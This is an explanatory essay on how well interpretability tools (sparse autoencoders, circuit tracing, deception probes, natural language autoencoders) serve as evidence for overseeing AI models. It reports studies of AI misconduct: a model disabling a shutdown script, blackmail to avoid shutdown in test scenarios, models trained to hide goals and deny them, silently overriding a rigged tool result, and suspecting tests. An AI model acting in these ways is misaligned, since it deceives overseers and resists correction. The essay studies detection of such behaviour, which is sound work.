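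For example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. They began with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they clarified that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they never had to examine its activations.

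Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Some readers of the team's post objected that choosing projects by their expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind most great discoveries. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to keep pursuing the ambitious goal.

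Much of the critical evidence came from people who had worked extensively on SAEs, within about two years of the 2023 papers that made them popular. Hope that SAEs would provide a complete list of a model's concepts has faded. This matters to overseers because a claim that a model lacks a particular concept depends on such a list. Google DeepMind kept using SAEs for exploration, which doesn't require a complete list.

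### How circuit tracing works

A list of active features does not explain an answer, because it leaves out which features influenced which. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, introduced a way to estimate those influences. The method first builds a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which a more readable component, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces the multi-layer perceptrons. These perceptrons are blocks that process each token separately, between the layers that move information from one token to another. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the blocks' outputs from their inputs.

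The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the method adds error terms equal to the difference between its predictions and the original blocks' outputs. With these terms, the replacement model gives exactly the original answer on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

The method also holds fixed the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on the earlier ones. As *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary, explains, the effects of features on one another then become linear. The direct contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is its strength times a fixed weight:

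$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The arrows in an attribution graph represent contributions like these. Suppose we ask a model for the colour of grass, and a feature that promotes the answer "green" receives a total input of 3.0. A feature for naming the colour green might contribute 1.7, the token "grass" 0.5, a feature for green in web colour codes 0.1, and error terms the remaining 0.7. Nearly a quarter of the input is therefore unexplained. A full graph can have a great many arrows, so researchers remove the weak ones before trying to read it.

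The graph describes the replacement model, but an overseer wants to know about the original. Researchers test the graph against the original model with interventions, turning a feature up or down inside that model and observing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

### "This is why the model answered as it did"

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attribution graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind a model's output, so a graph is not a complete account of why the model gave its answer. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the original paper, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about 25 per cent of prompts. It also notes that they do not explain why a model attends to one token rather than another, and that they are hard to read when a feature suppresses an output.

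"Satisfying" here is the researchers' judgment of their own explanations, not an accuracy rate. Published examples also tend to come from the successes, so they may give an overseer too favourable an impression. If a model did something alarming in one conversation, the investigators could not pick an easier prompt. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. Replication helps to show that others can produce such graphs, but it does not establish the share of prompts on which the graphs are informative.

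Even a readable graph depends on the accuracy of its labels. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to passages about green and promoted words for green, which would suggest similar labels. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when researchers asked for the code for green.

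Anthropic then tested how well such descriptions predict a feature's effect. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer in each group. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking averages 0.5.

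| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages where it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those passages, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual example passages, the ranking was barely better than chance. Adding information about a feature's connections helped, which supports tracing them. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and there were only ten groups, all deliberately difficult. Most features will not have such close doubles, but similar-looking features may be common around a concept like deception, because discussing it, detecting it in others and doing it involve much the same vocabulary.

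Interventions can correct a wrong label, but more than one explanation may still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might perform the computation by itself. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either holds. Both procedures give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

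Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one consistent interpretation of the same circuit. They also tested proposed procedures by changing internal values and comparing the effects with what each procedure predicted, and more than one got a perfect score. So although a correct prediction about an intervention is good evidence for an explanation, rival explanations may predict the same result.

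It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, which have many more possible circuits but also far more inputs that could rule some of them out. Rival explanations would do little harm if an overseer only wanted to know which intervention changes an answer, since they would all identify the same one. They become a problem if they predict the same behavior on the prompts researchers tried but different behavior on others. The same problem arose with models A and B in the discussion of SHAP, which had the same SHAP value even though one model's output rose and the other's fell.

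### Discoveries and interventions

The case for these tools is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the property it detects, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find features that people did not expect. Google DeepMind's team credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, that they plan ahead without showing it in their output, and, in an audit, that one model had a hidden goal its trainers had deliberately given it.

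An SAE also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones appeared to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking at punctuation. The team fixed the data, which made the linear probe's later success more credible. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using ordinary probes, so SAEs may not be the only way to find them. The discovery was still useful, even though the SAE did not provide a complete list of concepts.

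A discovery like this can begin with a doubtful label, because researchers can then test the label. Anthropic's May update describes a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. When the researchers amplified several features related to desperation, only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature had connections to acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it.

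This is much better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature can produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the feature is responsible when a model blackmails someone without any amplification. To test that, researchers would need to find such a case and check whether suppressing the feature stops the blackmail.

Finding the right feature is laborious. If 100 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 50,000 feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June describes one remedy, which is to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model named 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's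 most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Averaging removes useful detail as well as clutter. Given only a list of features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the matching turn from ten candidates 95 per cent of the time with ordinary features and 74 per cent with averaged ones, though it preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn in 77 per cent of comparisons. Averaged features are probably better for an overview, but a reviewer who relies on them could miss a brief deception in a long reply.

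### Why a silent feature proves less than an active one

Suppose a developer has a feature labelled "deception", and an overseer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model deceived the user in a certain conversation. Let *s* be the probability that the feature is active if the model deceived the user, and *q* the probability that it is active if the model did not. By Bayes' rule, an active feature multiplies the odds of deception by *s/q*, and an inactive one by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*).

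Suppose a feature is active in 30 per cent of deceptive conversations and 1 per cent of others. If the feature is active, the odds of deception are multiplied by 30, and the probability rises from 10 to 77 per cent. If it is inactive, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent. For inactivity to lower the odds by a factor of 30, the feature would have to be active in about 97 per cent of deceptive conversations.

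A value as low as 0.3 would not be surprising. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the SAE learned a direction for the relevant kind of deception, an 80 per cent chance that someone labelled it correctly if so, and a 60 per cent chance that it becomes active in a given case. Multiplying these gives about 0.34. The numbers are invented, but a claim that deception was absent depends on all three steps succeeding for every kind of deception the model might use, including kinds that nobody has thought to label.

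An active feature can also be weak evidence. If the "deception" feature also responds when a user asks for a story about a con artist, *q* might be 0.2, and the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. Searching through many features can turn up accidental matches. If each of 73,728 features had a one in a thousand chance of matching a pattern by accident, about 74 would match. A feature that researchers found by searching therefore needs a test on new cases.

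Researchers can test the label on a feature they have found. They can read more of the passages that activate it, check it on fresh conversations, and suppress it to see whether the behaviour changes. These checks have a good chance of exposing a wrong label. Researchers can't run them on a feature that their SAE never learned, so to measure how often the tool misses deception, they need conversations in which they already know that the model was deceiving someone.

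## Probes as evidence

Researchers train a probe on conversations that someone has labelled as honest or deceptive, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. The labels let researchers count the probe's mistakes, which a bank cannot do for SHAP values on its own credit model. But the labels are also the weakest part of the evidence, because nearly all the deceptive examples are staged.

### How a linear probe works

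To build a deception probe, researchers collect replies of both kinds, run the model on each and save the activations at a chosen layer. A linear probe, the simplest type, multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for replies labelled deceptive and close to 0 for those labelled honest. Suppose each activation has two numbers and training gives *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5) then has a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, while (0.5, 1) has a sum of −1 and a score of 0.27. A reply has many tokens, so researchers usually average over them.

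Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first activation but not the second, and a threshold of 0.9 would flag neither. A common method is to score a large set of ordinary replies, which are presumably honest, and pick the threshold at which the probe flags 1 per cent of them. This share is the false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

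Many studies report a single number that covers all thresholds, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can hide poor results at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 per cent of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 56.8 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. (The agents ran on Gemini, while the activations came from a different model processing the same transcripts.)

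### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive. A million replies then include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest replies, which is 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9 per cent, are right. In general, if a share π of replies is deceptive, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *q*, then

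$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

The probe is still useful as a filter, since it reduces a million replies to about 10,000 that need a closer look. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, running it on those replies would leave about 90 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because the same odd but honest reply may well trigger both detectors.

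### Apollo Research's probe

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an influential study of such probes in February 2025. Its researchers trained a linear probe on simple factual statements, each of which appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that training left out the end of each statement. The probe might see "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word was "largest" or "smallest", so it had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

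Apollo then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one scenario, a model acting as a trader uses an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on several such tests, and the reported detection rate was at least 96 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, later tried to replicate this in *Did you lie?*. They could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scored a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary replies. When they set the threshold using whole replies instead, detection on a role-playing data set fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

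The correction came 16 months after the study, so probes have a validation lag too. But finding the mistake required only the published code and some labelled replies.

### When the test differs from the training data

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard Apollo-style probe on ten deception data sets, using the small open model Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUC was 0.689. On one data set, in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished lies from honest replies, but the standard probe, trained on factual statements, did not detect it reliably.

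The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or of training facts. Choosing this wording is a little like choosing a value function for SHAP, because both decisions seem technical but can change the answer. With a probe, however, researchers can use labelled examples to find out which choice works for a particular kind of deception.

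A near-perfect score on matching data may be misleading, because a probe can learn an accidental cue. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. In one part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, distinguished lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.916.

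To remove that cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." On Llama, their main detectors built from role-played deception did no better than random directions. They also built a detector by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. It separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Across the whole benchmark, none of six detectors caught half the lies on any model when the threshold flagged 1 per cent of the honest replies in each data set.

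Probes can also raise many more false alarms when tested on data unlike their training data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, set thresholds to catch 90 per cent of lies. For all but the smallest models, probes trained and tested on similar data flagged fewer than 3 per cent of truthful replies. Probes trained on a different data set flagged more than 30 per cent for Qwen models, though the rate was lower for Llama models.

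Cooney's team examined a more worrying change, from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie. They built 13 planted-behaviour models, each with a hidden flaw for an auditing tool to find. One assumes the user is a woman and tailors its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, barely above chance. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, even though the old threshold had become almost useless.

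Better probes recovered much of that signal within months. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's final reply contradicted something it had reason to know. They tested larger probes, which combined activations from several layers and many tokens, on eight models with planted behaviours, seven of them from Cooney's team. These probes reached an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. An earlier failure may therefore reflect a weak probe or narrow training data, and doesn't show that lies are undetectable.

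The result is less impressive as evidence for looking inside models because a simple alternative performed about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe.

### Probes in Gemini

The clearest account of probes in production concerns misuse by customers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that check users' prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check each prompt.

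The table shows the error rates of a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge the same prompts.

| Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
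| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks using newly written jailbreaks | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 200 tokens, which score 5 each, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short request still stands out. This change largely solved the problem without training on long prompts, but new jailbreaks still got past the selected probe more than 40 per cent of the time.

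Kramár's team also tried sending the selected probe's least certain 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

This is good evidence that probes can help against misuse, where an expert can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. It is much weaker evidence that they can help against deception, where the right label depends on what the model believes.

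*Telling FIBS* argues for using probes to monitor risky AI agents as well. In its tests, agents had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model reading the transcript. But the false-alarm rate applies to each step, so if false alarms were independent, an honest agent taking 50 steps would trigger at least one about 39 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

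### What a measured error rate makes possible

A probe's alarm can be wrong, and anyone with labelled replies and access to the model's activations can measure how often. A regulator could therefore require, for example, that a probe catch 90 per cent of a specified kind of deception with no more than one false alarm per 10,000 replies. A developer could fail that test, whereas a bank can hardly fail a requirement to produce a SHAP chart, because the software always produces one.

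Measured rates also reveal the value judgment behind a threshold. Kramár's team chose theirs by giving a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. This is reasonable for a service where attacks are very rare and false alarms would annoy many customers. A regulator who worried more about attacks could identify that weight as the point of disagreement and ask for a different one.

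However, the evidence is better for the false alarm rate than for the detection rate. If deception is rare, almost all ordinary traffic is honest, so a developer can measure false alarms on real replies. About 30,000 honest replies without an alarm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Measuring the detection rate requires examples of deception, and researchers have to produce most of those themselves.

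### Labels from staged cases

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond that way to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

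Role-play is another difficulty. In one common test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to this identity so firmly that calling itself Qwen may not have been a lie.

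Even factual labels can be wrong. Cooney and his co-authors had a language model check the answer key for one part of Liars' Bench, and its results differed from the key for 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies. If a third of the supposed lies were honest answers, a perfect lie detector would flag only two-thirds of them, while a probe that had only learned to recognise staged scenarios might flag them all.

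Evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on instructed lies can catch spontaneous ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to. On the resulting replies, the best probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.893, compared with 0.934 for one trained on spontaneous lies. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model and from scenarios that another AI system wrote.

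Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found a much larger gap. Their probes separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but flagged only 9 per cent of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent from a 70-billion-parameter one. Spontaneous lies made up just 4 per cent of the larger model's deceptive replies, so the probe's overall AUC on that model was still 0.98. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the probes, because some of the labels look doubtful. In one supposed lie, the model told a religious leader about explosives hidden in donation shipments in nearly the same words as the truthful version.

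*Telling FIBS* reports a similar case. The probe scored an AUC of only 0.63 on a model trained to give wrong answers to maths questions and deny doing so. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had this habit, and the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of it. They may be right, but a developer could explain away almost any missed lie by saying that the model believed it.

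They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but to behave normally with free users. The probe detected 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. An auditor who asked only as a free user could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

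Training a model against a probe can also degrade the probe, so an error rate measured before such training may not hold afterwards.

A developer might not notice that a probe's detection rate was lower in real use than in testing. Suppose the probe in the base-rate example catches 95 per cent of staged lies but only 20 per cent of real ones. In a million replies, it would raise 10,019 alarms instead of 10,094, a difference well within normal variation, and it would miss 80 deceptive replies. To find one of these by checking unflagged replies at random, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 on average and recognise the lie.

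## Written descriptions of a model's activations as evidence

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes one activation and produces a short English description of it. Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, an NLA needs no labels, so an auditor can read its descriptions for things nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method on 7 May. The researchers work at Anthropic, which had already used the method in a safety audit.

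### A describer and a rebuilder

The two language models in an NLA, a describer and a rebuilder, both start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. The rebuilder sees only those passages and has to produce the original activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R(z)* the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared error:

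$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. An NLA that wrote the same sentence every time would score at most 0. The NLAs in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8.

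The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely when it leads the rebuilder to closely match the original activations.

Neither copy can do its job at first. A language model has not been trained to take an activation in place of a token, and the untrained describer produced nonsense. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. Training on these answers raised the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. The describer thus first learned to describe activations from guesses that Claude made from the text alone, and a penalty during later training keeps its writing close to what it learned from them.

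Each NLA description can take about 500 tokens, so generating one for every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an auditor has to choose which positions to examine. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a simple rule based on the structure of a chat can help. On three of four data sets, reading the descriptions at the 5 per cent of positions the rule picked was almost as likely to turn up a relevant one as reading them all.

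### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five such conversations, each with an answer in a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

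The model seemed to have become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, so the team suspected faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is probably the best evidence for NLAs in the paper, because the conclusion no longer depends on them. Anyone with access to the training data can check that the faulty examples exist, even if the descriptions were wrong in many details. (Proving that the examples caused the switching would require training the model again without them.)

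In another case from the audit, a user asked the model to compute a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph doesn't test that interpretation, which would matter most to an overseer.

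The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the new line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

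A second edit is more persuasive because it didn't contain the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applying the resulting difference to the model's activations made odd answers much more common. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state affects the answer, but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and that all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

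### Signs that the model suspected a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm than faulty training data because nobody can look up whether a model believed it was in a test. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in a scenario where it could use his affair to prevent its own shutdown. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

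To measure this more widely, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and obtained a description for each token. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they flagged a transcript if at least one did. The second model agreed with human graders on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that this procedure flagged 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

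The percentages depend on the number of tokens. If 0.1 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the procedure would wrongly flag 5 per cent of transcripts with 50 tokens and 18 per cent with 200. The researchers therefore use the figures only to compare conditions, and they made three comparisons:

- Evaluations generally produced higher rates than real use. Two of 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.
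- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.
- Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same results. The third comparison partly answers this objection, because the added direction came from a prompt that explicitly stated the model was under test. But it shows that the describer can detect such a signal when researchers insert it, and the model may still not have believed it was being tested in an ordinary run. Some of the flagged descriptions from SWE-bench named the benchmark, but a model can recognise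 a famous benchmark without behaving differently because of it.

The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. But even tokens right beside a written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Descriptions that contain no sign of awareness are therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware.

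### Claims that the text contradicts

NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary text, then had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about named people and other entities 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team recommends reading for repeated themes.

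The versions that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in these versions' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but it offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

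Working only from one of these same descriptions, another language model could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can evidently carry a lot of information even if most of its statements are false.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed about level as reconstruction improved. Lek's team retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as the share of variance explained rose.

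All of these error rates are for claims about the text, which an auditor could check by reading it. An NLA is worth using for its claims about what the model suspects, plans or conceals. The rates can't be used to tell whether those claims are more or less accurate than claims about names and dates.

### How a false description can pass

Suppose that a model's activation is (1, 0) when it suspects a test and (0, 1) when it doesn't. Two NLAs describe it as follows:

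| Activation | NLA A | NLA B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "The model suspects a test" | "The user is French" |
| (0, 1) | "The model sees an ordinary request" | "The user is Dutch" |

Each rebuilder has learned which activation goes with which sentence, so both NLAs reconstruct perfectly and explain all of the variance. Only A's descriptions are true. In general, take any NLA and replace every description *z* with a different one, π(*z*), never using the same replacement twice. A new rebuilder *R′* can undo the replacement:

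$$R'(\pi(z)) = R(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert h - R'(\pi(z)) \rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The two NLAs then have identical errors, so the score can't be used to distinguish a true description from a consistent false one. If a real NLA behaves more like A, this is due to something other than the score, such as the summaries Claude wrote, the penalty that preserves their style, and the describer's existing ability in English.

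In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the starting summaries matter by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other started from false summaries that they had asked Claude to write.

| Starting summaries | Share of variance explained | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
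| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLA, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Its descriptions probably worked because they usually got the last words of the text right. Another NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token still explained 0.67 of the variance.

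Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it didn't help reconstruction. The experiment used little training data, and even its ordinary NLA gave far less accurate descriptions than the one for Opus 4.6, although the Opus NLA explained less of the variance (0.61).

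Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. For the released Qwen version, it got worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true figure is higher, since the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, paraphrasing a description did little harm to reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

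Dingeto also found something like NLA B. In artificial settings where the right description was known exactly, all five standard training runs produced private codes, which were false statements that the rebuilder had learned to rely on. An independently trained rebuilder could make little use of them.

Anthropic's team tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Activations were reconstructed almost as accurately from the altered descriptions, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording. The descriptions could still contain false statements, because a false claim such as "The user is French" would keep its meaning when translated.

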